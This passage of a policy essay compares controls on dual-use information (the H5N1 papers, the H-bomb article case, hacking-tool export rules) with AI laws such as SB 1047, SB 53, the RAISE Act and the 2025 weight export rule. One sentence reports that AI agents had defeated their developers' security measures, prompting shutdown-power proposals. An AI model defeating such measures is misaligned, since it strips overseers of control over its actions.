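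The board's plan required someone to decide which scientists could see the full papers. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that no authority was both able and willing to do this, because one laboratory was in the Netherlands and the journals had readers everywhere.

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse soon, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. It expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that withholding them would damage cooperation with other countries. The minority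 thought Fouchier's virus did seem to be both airborne and about as lethal as the original, and that existing surveillance was too slow to make much use of the findings. The eighteen voters had the full data and a classified briefing, but still disagreed about how easily someone could misuse one paper. A regulator judging a model before release should expect similar disagreements.

The Dutch government had a legal power that the American board lacked, because a European Union regulation required a licence to send listed dual-use technology outside the Union, even by email. The list included technology for highly pathogenic H5 viruses. When the government required a licence for Fouchier's manuscript, it was, according to Enemark (2017) in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, the first time any European government had required an export permit before a scientist could submit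 a manuscript to an international journal. Fouchier at first refused to apply. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quoted him as saying, "We are convinced we do not need one." He argued that his work fell under the regulation's exemption for basic scientific research. But he risked up to six years in prison, so he applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

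Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013, but an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. It reasoned that Erasmus had asked for a licence and received one, so there had never been a case to decide. No ruling now in force settles whether the experiment was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the Dutch researcher Koos van der Bruggen said that scientists still assumed they needed a licence. He noted that, formally, a paper in a Dutch journal might not need one, although readers around the world could see it within minutes.

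The licence requirement could work only before publication, because the regulation also exempted information in the public domain. The dispute delayed Fouchier's paper by about seven months. *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that 40 flu researchers also stopped such experiments for a year. Enemark thought the Dutch government had faced too crude a choice between censorship and full publication, and proposed a permit to send sensitive findings only to selected recipients.

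### From manuscripts to experiments

NSABB argued in 2012 that officials should identify dangerous research early, not when a manuscript is ready to publish. Current US policy follows that advice. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, replaces a series of earlier policies and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers research on biological agents if it could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or infect new hosts. Fouchier's experiment would almost certainly qualify.

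Scientists who want federal money for biological research must now go through several steps:

1. They state in writing whether the project meets the definition or might meet it.
2. If it might, they and a review panel at their institution assess the risks and benefits, and plan how to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
3. A single federal review body examines the plan, within 90 days where practicable, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency.
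4. If the funded work may nevertheless have crossed the line, they stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Laboratories without federal money are only encouraged to follow the policy, because a wider ban would need legislation.

The policy does little about publication. It suggests that journals "could consider" stricter review, although a funding agency can restrict information sharing as a condition of a grant. It does not change export controls. It also exempts purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. Training a biological AI model and publishing its weights would therefore usually fall outside the ban.

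Researchers have objected to the breadth of the definition, which covers any pathogen rather than a fixed list. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes him and reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology's strategy chief, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, would rather the government invested in safer facilities and training. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026), a list of regulatory changes, still described the flagged research as paused until the National Institutes of Health set its own requirements.

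### The hydrogen-bomb article

American law treats information about nuclear weapons more strictly than information about viruses. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued the secrecy of the wartime bomb project by creating a category called Restricted Data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. Under the 1954 version of the Act, the category covers all data that the government has not declassified on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction), and the use of that material to produce energy.

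Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the start. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government had to show only that the information fitted the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act required. It did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. On this theory, a private citizen could produce Restricted Data from library books.

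Howard Morland, a freelance writer, did something close to that. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, commissioned him to write about nuclear secrecy, and he worked out the principles of the hydrogen bomb without access to classified documents. *U.S. v. The Progressive* recounts how the magazine's managing editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy in February 1979 to check its accuracy. Officials decided that it contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

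On March 9 a federal trial judge, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked publication, and later that month he issued a preliminary injunction to keep the block in place during the lawsuit. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He held that the Act authorized the injunction and that he could have issued it even without the Act, because publication was likely to cause direct, immediate and irreparable injury to the nation. The government had failed to meet that test in the Pentagon Papers case eight years earlier. The decision therefore gives some support to anyone who wants to block dangerous technical information, although, like *Karn*, it binds no other court.

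The magazine asked Warren to reconsider, arguing that the article's three key concepts were already in the public domain, so the injunction could not keep them from other countries (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979). Warren refused to lift the order, and the magazine appealed.

On September 16, 1979, before the appeals court ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter explaining how the bomb worked. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had written it to a senator and sent copies to several newspapers. On September 17, the government announced that it would drop the case, because an injunction against one magazine could no longer keep the information secret. *The H-Bomb Case* puts the length of the restraint at six months and nineteen days. *The Progressive* published Morland's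 article that November.

The government did not give up the doctrine when it asked the court to end the case. It also asked the court to keep protecting its secret filings, some of which it called more sensitive than Morland's article. According to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time, the government also referred to a preliminary inquiry into possible crimes under the Act, and the magazine's lawyer warned that future writers would censor themselves. The Restricted Data category remains in the law, and no appeals court has decided whether the First Amendment lets the government apply it to information that private citizens work out for themselves.

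A similar law for weights would cover a company's own model from the end of training, whether or not anyone exported it. But Congress would find it much harder to define which weights the law covers, because a bomb design has one use, while the same weights can help a user repair a browser or attack it.

### The export control on hacking tools

That difficulty caused most of the trouble with the control on hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, including the United States, Russia and most of the European Union, that agree on lists of dual-use goods and technology, which each member writes into its own export law. In December 2013 the group added controls related to "intrusion software". Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) explains that the targets were internet monitoring centres and the spyware governments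 use to break into people's devices.

The group defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and then either extracts or changes data, or alters a program's normal running so that the program follows outside instructions. The group controlled the systems for creating, operating and delivering this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

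The definition depended on a technique that both attackers and defenders use. Most serious exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) change how a program normally runs. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove the flaw is real, then sends it to the manufacturer with an explanation. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Security companies also use tools that create and deliver exploits to break into their clients' networks, with permission.

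The US draft, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) published that May, made this worse. The Government Contractor, a legal newsletter, explained that the draft would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions, and that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". In most cases, an American would also have needed a licence to share such knowledge with a foreign person, even a colleague in the same office. The digital-rights group EFF (2015) pointed out that Britain's version did not try to control exploits themselves or affect the reporting of flaws. The American draft could be read to cover both exploits and the reporting of flaws.

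Security researchers and companies objected strongly. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that the draft was vague and overbroad, and that the bureau's attempts to clarify it had not helped. In Defense Daily's *Congressman, Industry and NGOs Warn U.S. Cyber Proposals on Wassenaar Too Broad*, a representative of the networking company Cisco said that the people needed to secure a complex network rarely all work in one country. More than a hundred members of Congress asked the White House to intervene, according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*.

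The draft might also have required a researcher to get a licence before sending an exploit privately to a foreign manufacturer, which could have fixed the flaw before criminals learned of it. Posting the same exploit for anyone to download would have needed no licence, because the EAR's exclusion for published material still applied. Staged releases of model weights face the same problem.

The United States never put the draft into force. In 2016 it went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate, and in December 2017 they agreed on two main exemptions from the technology controls. The first covers "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The second covers "cyber incident response", which means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. The members also narrowed the control on tools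 for operating intrusion software, so that it covers only tools for "command and control" of that software, and exempted ordinary software updates.

The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Its licence exception allows exports of many security tools to most countries. The exception does not cover exports to many foreign government customers, or any export where the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool to break into a system without its owner's permission.

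These fixes based the controls on the recipient and the purpose rather than the technique. That works when a company sells spyware to a police force, because the company knows its customer, but it would not work for weights that anyone can download.

Export controls also could not undo a leak. In July 2015 hackers published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company that needed export licences for its products. Within days, criminals were using one of the company's exploits. Italy could still restrict Hacking Team's sales, and later withdrew its general export licence, but could not retrieve the leaked code.

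### Laboratories, fissile material and computers

Some forms of control remained after the bird-flu methods and the bomb's principles were published. Anyone who wants to use Fouchier's paper still needs a laboratory, biological materials and practical skill. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) argues that much of this skill comes from hands-on experience and is hard to learn from a publication. Governments can also monitor the materials. Under new US rules, scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the national screening policy by July 2027. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and the fission bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Few countries can make either, and international inspectors track much of the world's supply.

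Running released weights requires only computers, though the biggest models need large ones. Kimi K3's weights would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, far more than an ordinary machine's memory. But anyone can rent suitable hardware by the hour, and businesses use the same hardware for ordinary work, so restricting access to it is a much weaker safeguard than restricting access to plutonium.

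In a cyberattack the target is also a computer, so an attacker who has the weights and the hardware to run them may need little else. A model such as GLM-5.3, which can build working exploits, supplies much of the skill as well as the information. The decision to release such a model is therefore more important than the decision to publish the bird-flu papers was, because a cyberattack has no later physical step at which a government could stop the attacker.

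A model could reduce the skill needed to make a biological weapon by answering questions and helping to find mistakes, which a printed paper cannot do, but its user would still have to obtain materials and carry out the laboratory work. DNA screening and laboratory security would therefore remain useful after the weights were public. This makes the bird-flu comparison fit biological risks better than cyber risks, although a model can advise on many more experiments than a paper describes.

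Cyber defenders can fix a software flaw and send the fix to millions of devices, so delay is more valuable than it was in 1979, when an injunction kept *The Progressive* from printing its hydrogen-bomb article for about half a year. Readers could not have used that time to protect themselves from hydrogen bombs. Defenders had about four months to find and fix flaws between the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and the public release of GLM-5.3, although updates reach some users slowly.

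Released weights are harder to control than pathogens or fissile material, because anyone who has them can make perfect copies for almost no money. Before release, weights are in one way easier to control than an idea. Nobody can work out a model's weights from public documents, as Hansen could with the bomb's principles. A rival has to train a comparable model, which takes so much computing power that few organizations can do it. This physical limit on training leaves a regulator with a small number of developers to inspect, but some of them are in China, beyond an American regulator's reach.

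Hosting also solves a problem that NSABB faced in 2011, when it could not find a way to give the full papers only to scientists who needed them. Any scientist who received a paper could have copied it, but a developer can let selected people use a hosted model without giving them its weights. Withholding weights therefore hinders most researchers less than withholding a paper's methods would. It mainly affects those who need the weights themselves.

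## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

In August 2024 California's Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions before releasing them. It was the first bill passed by a US legislature to combine safety certification of advanced models with liability for the harm they cause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York have since enacted narrower laws, and in November 2026 Newsom proposed reviving several of the powers he had rejected.

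### The early draft and the perjury clause

Early drafts applied to any "covered model", meaning one above a size threshold, and included a test for whether it had a "hazardous capability". According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a model had one if it made any of four kinds of catastrophe significantly easier to cause. These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person, and anything comparably severe. A capability counted even if it emerged only after fine-tuning (further training on new data), so a developer could not rely on safeguards that users could train away.

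A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training began. The April 2024 version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), renamed this a "limited duty exemption". To claim it, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability in a model that did not yet exist, and certify that conclusion under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. An honest mistake would not have been a crime, because perjury requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false, but critics feared that developers could go to prison for a wrong prediction.

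The Legislature removed the exemption, the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division before it passed the bill. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), instead required developers to take reasonable care. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that this is the default standard in common law, and that developers did not have to prove a model was safe or prevent every harm.

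### What the final bill required

Three definitions set the bill's reach:

- A *covered model* was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new one if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.
- A *covered model derivative* was a copy of a covered model, including an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies.
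- A *critical harm* was one of the catastrophes in the early draft, with small changes. For cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, mass casualties now counted as well as $500 million of damage.

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation. Critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. The definition therefore included a marginal-risk test, and a small open-weight model below the thresholds would have counted as one of those other sources.

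The developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include tests for the risk of critical harm, and explain how those tests dealt with changes that other people might make to the model.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests.
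3. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.
4. Within 30 days of release, and every year afterwards, a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the state's Attorney General.
5. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.
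6. It had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours.

An earlier version of SB 1047 left a gap for models that a company kept to itself. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted in July that the ban on dangerous use did not mention private use. The final text extended the ban to any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

SB 1047 would not have required a regulator's approval. Developers would have certified their own compliance, and could have submitted the first statement a month after releasing the weights. Auditors would have checked whether the developer had followed the rules, without certifying that the model was safe. The main protection for an open-weight model would therefore have been the developer's fear of a lawsuit.

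The Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty if a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The Attorney General could also seek damages and a court order. A developer could not use a contract to pass its liability on to users.

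### Who answers for a stranger's changes

Suppose a developer spends just over $100 million on just over 10^26 operations to train a model and publishes the weights, and a stranger then spends $12 million fine-tuning it. At the same price per operation, $12 million buys about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, less than half of the 3 × 10^25 needed to create a new covered model. The fine-tuned model is therefore a derivative, and the original developer's duties extend to it. The stranger would become responsible only if computing prices had fallen by at least 60 percent. The $12 million would then buy enough operations to make the fine-tuned model a new covered model, with the stranger as its developer.

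The final text is unclear about the $2 million case. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less. That was probably a drafting error, since Foley & Lardner's summary of the July version gives only the limit on operations, and a court might have corrected it. Even on the literal reading, the original developer might still have been responsible, because the ban on release also covered harm that the original model "materially enabled", and the developer had to test for the effects of later modification.

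| What the stranger spends | Status of the result | Who owes the safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Probably a derivative, though the text is ambiguous | Probably the original developer |
| $12 million, under 3 × 10^25 operations | Derivative | The original developer |
| $12 million, at least 3 × 10^25 operations | New covered model | The stranger |

A developer that owed these duties would not have been liable for every misuse. The Attorney General would have had to show a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care or a release despite an unreasonable risk. The original developer's duties also would not have protected a stranger who broke some other law. In the third case, the original developer might still have faced a claim that its release had materially enabled the harm, and its protocol would have had to consider in advance whether someone could use its model to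 create another covered model.

The shutdown duty was narrower. A "full shutdown" meant stopping training and any covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". After publishing a model, the original developer had to be able to turn off its own copies but not those held by others. Anyone whose fine-tuning created a new covered model had to be able to turn off the copies they controlled. The bill also required a company renting out a very large computing cluster to be able to cut off a customer who used enough of it to train a covered model. Only this shutdown provision might have stopped someone else's copy of a published model, and it would not have reached anyone using smaller or private hardware.

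SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only models that developers directly controlled, but its release ban and duty to take reasonable care applied to derivatives whether or not the developer controlled them. News reports did not always make this distinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described both the liability and the shutdown duty as covering models that developers "directly control".

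### The dispute over open models

Developers of open models objected that the bill would hold them responsible for changes to their models that they could neither see nor prevent. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement and the liability would discourage people from sharing models and building on them. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, wanted lawmakers to regulate applications instead of general-purpose technology, which he compared to an electric motor that can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The company's article *California Reframes AI Regulations* later called the bill "deeply flawed" and said its faults included making developers liable if people used their models to cause significant damage.

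The Legislature amended the bill several times in response to these complaints. It limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, made people who did very expensive fine-tuning responsible for the models they produced, and replaced the perjury clause with a compliance statement. It also reserved a seat for the open-source community on the nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved changes to the thresholds.

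Supporters, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought the remaining burden was modest. Zvi stressed in his guide that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the bill did not apply to anyone who spent less than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, unless they rented out a very large cluster. A university laboratory or a start-up adapting a published model would almost never have reached those amounts. Although developers cannot control what happens after release, they can test beforehand what a hostile user could do with a model and decide whether to release it.

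OpenAI showed with gpt-oss in 2025 that a developer can run such tests. For most models, the bill would have meant paperwork, but it could have worked as a ban on an open-weight model if tests showed that the altered model was dangerous. The provider of a hosted model could respond by tightening its safeguards. An open-weight developer would have few safeguards that survived retraining, so reasonable care might have required it to withhold the weights. The amendments did not change that, and I doubt any amendment could have without giving up the bill's purpose.

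It is hard to estimate how often this would have happened. The threshold for critical harm was high enough to exclude a model that helped criminals steal a few million dollars from ordinary companies. The cyber part of the definition required an attack on critical infrastructure, and the released models of 2024 were poor at long attacks of any kind.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill selected models for regulation by the cost and computing power of their training. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He did not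 mention open models.

Newsom's two complaints about SB 1047 support different changes to the law. If small models can be dangerous, a safety law should cover more of them, but a law based on how people use a model would exempt many of the uses that SB 1047 covered. A rule about use also suits open weights poorly, because the developer does not know at release who will use the model or for what. Newsom was right that a compute threshold is a poor proxy for danger, particularly as training becomes more efficient, but it does let a developer work out before training whether the law will apply.

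Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it rested on evidence. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), the bill's sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world and said they would keep working on legislation.

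### SB 53 replaces prohibition with disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which drew on the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

Despite Newsom's objection to compute thresholds, SB 53 kept one. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost. The heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $500 million. According to the law's findings, smaller companies' models may also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which may then require further legislation.

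Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. When large developers release a model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers publish a simpler report that covers matters such as the model's intended uses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty, according to a comparison by Mondaq, is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

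SB 53 does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it does not impose a shutdown duty or require an annual outside audit. Legislators dropped the audit requirement last. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of the bill that would have required audits from 2030, to give the new auditing profession time to grow. The committee's later analysis shows that the requirement was gone by September.

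The law counts publishing weights as deployment, which it defines to include making a model available for "modification" or "copying". An open-weight developer therefore has to publish the same reports as the provider of a hosted model. However, the security practices in a large developer's framework need only cover "unreleased model weights", which makes sense because anyone can download the released ones.

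In the earlier example, the stranger would have no duties under SB 53, whether they spent $2 million or $12 million. To count as a frontier developer, they would have to use more than 10^26 operations themselves, and they used far fewer. The original developer would not be liable under SB 53 just because the stranger's version caused harm, although it might have to report the incident if it found out. SB 53 can restrict an open release only if the developer's own framework already does. For instance, the developer could be penalized for publishing a model's weights after promising to withhold those of any model that crossed a certain danger threshold.

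SB 53 also changed the baseline for marginal risk. It excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot discount a risk because a rival's open-weight model gives the same dangerous answer. For information, at least, this resembles the pre-AI baseline that critics of marginal risk prefer, and it prevents developers from using each release to justify the next. The effect is limited because risks that meet the law's definition lead to assessment and disclosure, not a prohibition.

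### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar course, but its governor negotiated changes to the bill instead of vetoing it. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and it was closer to SB 1047. The State Senate's original text required developers to test whether someone could misuse or modify their models, or use them to create other models, in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

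Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its final form largely copies SB 53's definitions and duties. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the main changes from earlier versions were the removal of outside audits and whistleblower protections, and lower fines. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and exempted academic research.

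Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's signing memo on incidents involving a frontier model that "an unaffiliated third party" has modified. A developer that reports such an incident may describe the limits of what it knows. This sensibly answers the complaint about strangers' changes, because it asks the developer for information without assuming that it can see or control every copy. But the state may learn little from a developer that first hears of an attack in the news.

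### Open-source developers and the 2026 amendments

In 2026 open-source developers won changes to another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act. The act, enacted in 2025, requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and to pass an age range to applications. This suits Apple or Microsoft, but *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) explains that it does not suit versions of Linux maintained by volunteers, which may have no central accounts. The act also seemed to make people responsible for compliance even if they had only contributed code to someone else's system.

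After developers and open-source organizations objected, legislators revised a follow-up bill, AB 1856. The revision limited the rules to complete consumer products and excluded anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater concludes more broadly that a developer's obligations should reflect its actual knowledge and control, but does not argue that open projects should be exempt from regulation.

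SB 1047's amended shutdown duty already followed that principle. The licence exemption would be much riskier for model weights. An age rule can exempt volunteer-run Linux systems and still cover most children's devices, but if a safety law exempted any model with a permissive licence, a company could avoid it by choosing such a licence, and nobody could recall the exempt models. A law that judges developers by their knowledge and control should impose most duties before the weights are published, when the developer still controls every copy and can test the model.

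### Newsom returns to the shutdown switch

Newsom changed his position in 2026 because AI agents had defeated their developers' security measures. In September, his *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) started work on stronger rules, and he signed laws on private AI auditors the same month. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived the "kill switch", the shutdown power in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

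The resulting report, released on November 18, goes further than SB 1047 in several respects. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit how AI is used to design more powerful AI. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers of large systems would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and show that they can shut their models down.

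On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed (KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026)). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

The independent tests could catch a dangerous open-weight model before its release if the law lets someone act on the results. As in 2024, the shutdown power could not stop a copy on a private machine. A state order could stop a hosted model and might reach copies at cloud companies in California. Lawmakers will also have to decide which copies a developer must be able to shut down. If they choose every copy, no open-weight developer could comply, and the rule would effectively ban releasing the weights of any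 covered model. SB 1047 avoided that result by limiting the duty to models "controlled by a developer".

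## The 2025 US export rule for model weights

In January 2025, less than four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the federal government used the same threshold, 10^26 training operations, in an export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The law firm Steptoe called this the first export control on model weights. The rule also restricted exports of advanced AI chips. It placed no new limits on foreign customers who used a hosted model over the internet.

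BIS suspended the whole rule two days before exporters had to comply, so it never enforced the control on model weights. There are no licence decisions to study, so any analysis has to rely on the rule's text and the reasons BIS gave for the rule.

### Which weights needed a licence

BIS numbers each entry on its list of controlled items. The entry for weights is 4E091, where "4" stands for computers and "E" for technology. It covers the "parameters" (any values learned during training) of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations.

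The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, but not data collection. For a simple network with N parameters, trained on D pieces of data, the rule's method gives about 6 × N × D operations. For each piece of data, each parameter takes about two operations to process it and four more to work out how the parameter should be adjusted. A language model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, would use 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

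BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay under the threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations that trained it. Read literally, this has the odd result that a small model can need a licence when the larger model that generated its training data does not. If a company trains a closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses its outputs to train a second one with 4 × 10^25, the first stays under the threshold, but the second has a total of at least 1.3 × 10^26 and needs a licence.

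BIS chose 10^26 because weights below that level were already stored all over the world and similar models were available from foreign developers. Its experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier. The bureau defended training compute as a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

A model above 10^26 could still escape the control in three ways.

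Entry 4E091 does not cover weights that count as published under the EAR's general exclusion, so a developer could post a model of any size for anyone to download.

The second exclusion covered closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download. The cutoff was the number of training operations needed to match the best open-weight model on a range of common benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations needed no licence. The effective threshold was therefore the higher of 10^26 operations and this cutoff. Better training methods would not lower the cutoff once it was set, so the threshold could rise but not fall.

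The third exclusion was for private models built on open weights. A company could download an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result to itself without needing a licence, provided the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the matching number, whichever was higher. (The explanatory preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation itself has 2.5 × 10^25.)

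An exporter could classify its own model using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. It could also ask BIS to classify the model.

### Three imaginary models

Suppose matching the best open-weight model takes 6 × 10^25 operations. The effective threshold is then 10^26, and the limit on extra training is 2.5 × 10^25. If a developer later publishes a stronger model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the limit on extra training to 5 × 10^25.

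| Closed model | Before the new open release | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Licence needed | No licence |
| Trained from scratch with 3 × 10^26 operations, but inefficiently | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Best open model of the day, plus 4.5 × 10^25 operations of private training | Licence needed | No licence |

The release of a new open model can end the export control on an existing model, even though neither the existing model nor the regulation has changed. The new model could come from any country, so a Chinese release could end the control on an American company's weights.

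The second model shows that the regulation does not match BIS's description of it. According to the preamble, closed models "less powerful" than the best open one would need no licence. But under the regulation, the requirement depends on the number of training operations, not on ability. The inefficient model would need a licence even if it scored below the new open one, because its developer had used more than 2 × 10^26 operations to train it.

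The third model would need a licence at first because its total is 1.05 × 10^26 operations and its private training exceeds the limit. After the new release, the same amount of private training on a much stronger base would fall within the limit. All three developers could avoid the control at any time by publishing their weights.

### Who could receive controlled weights

The licence requirement applied to every country, but BIS made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven countries in western and northern Europe. Such a company could receive controlled weights without a licence if it stored them in a facility that met specified security standards. The facility could not be in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

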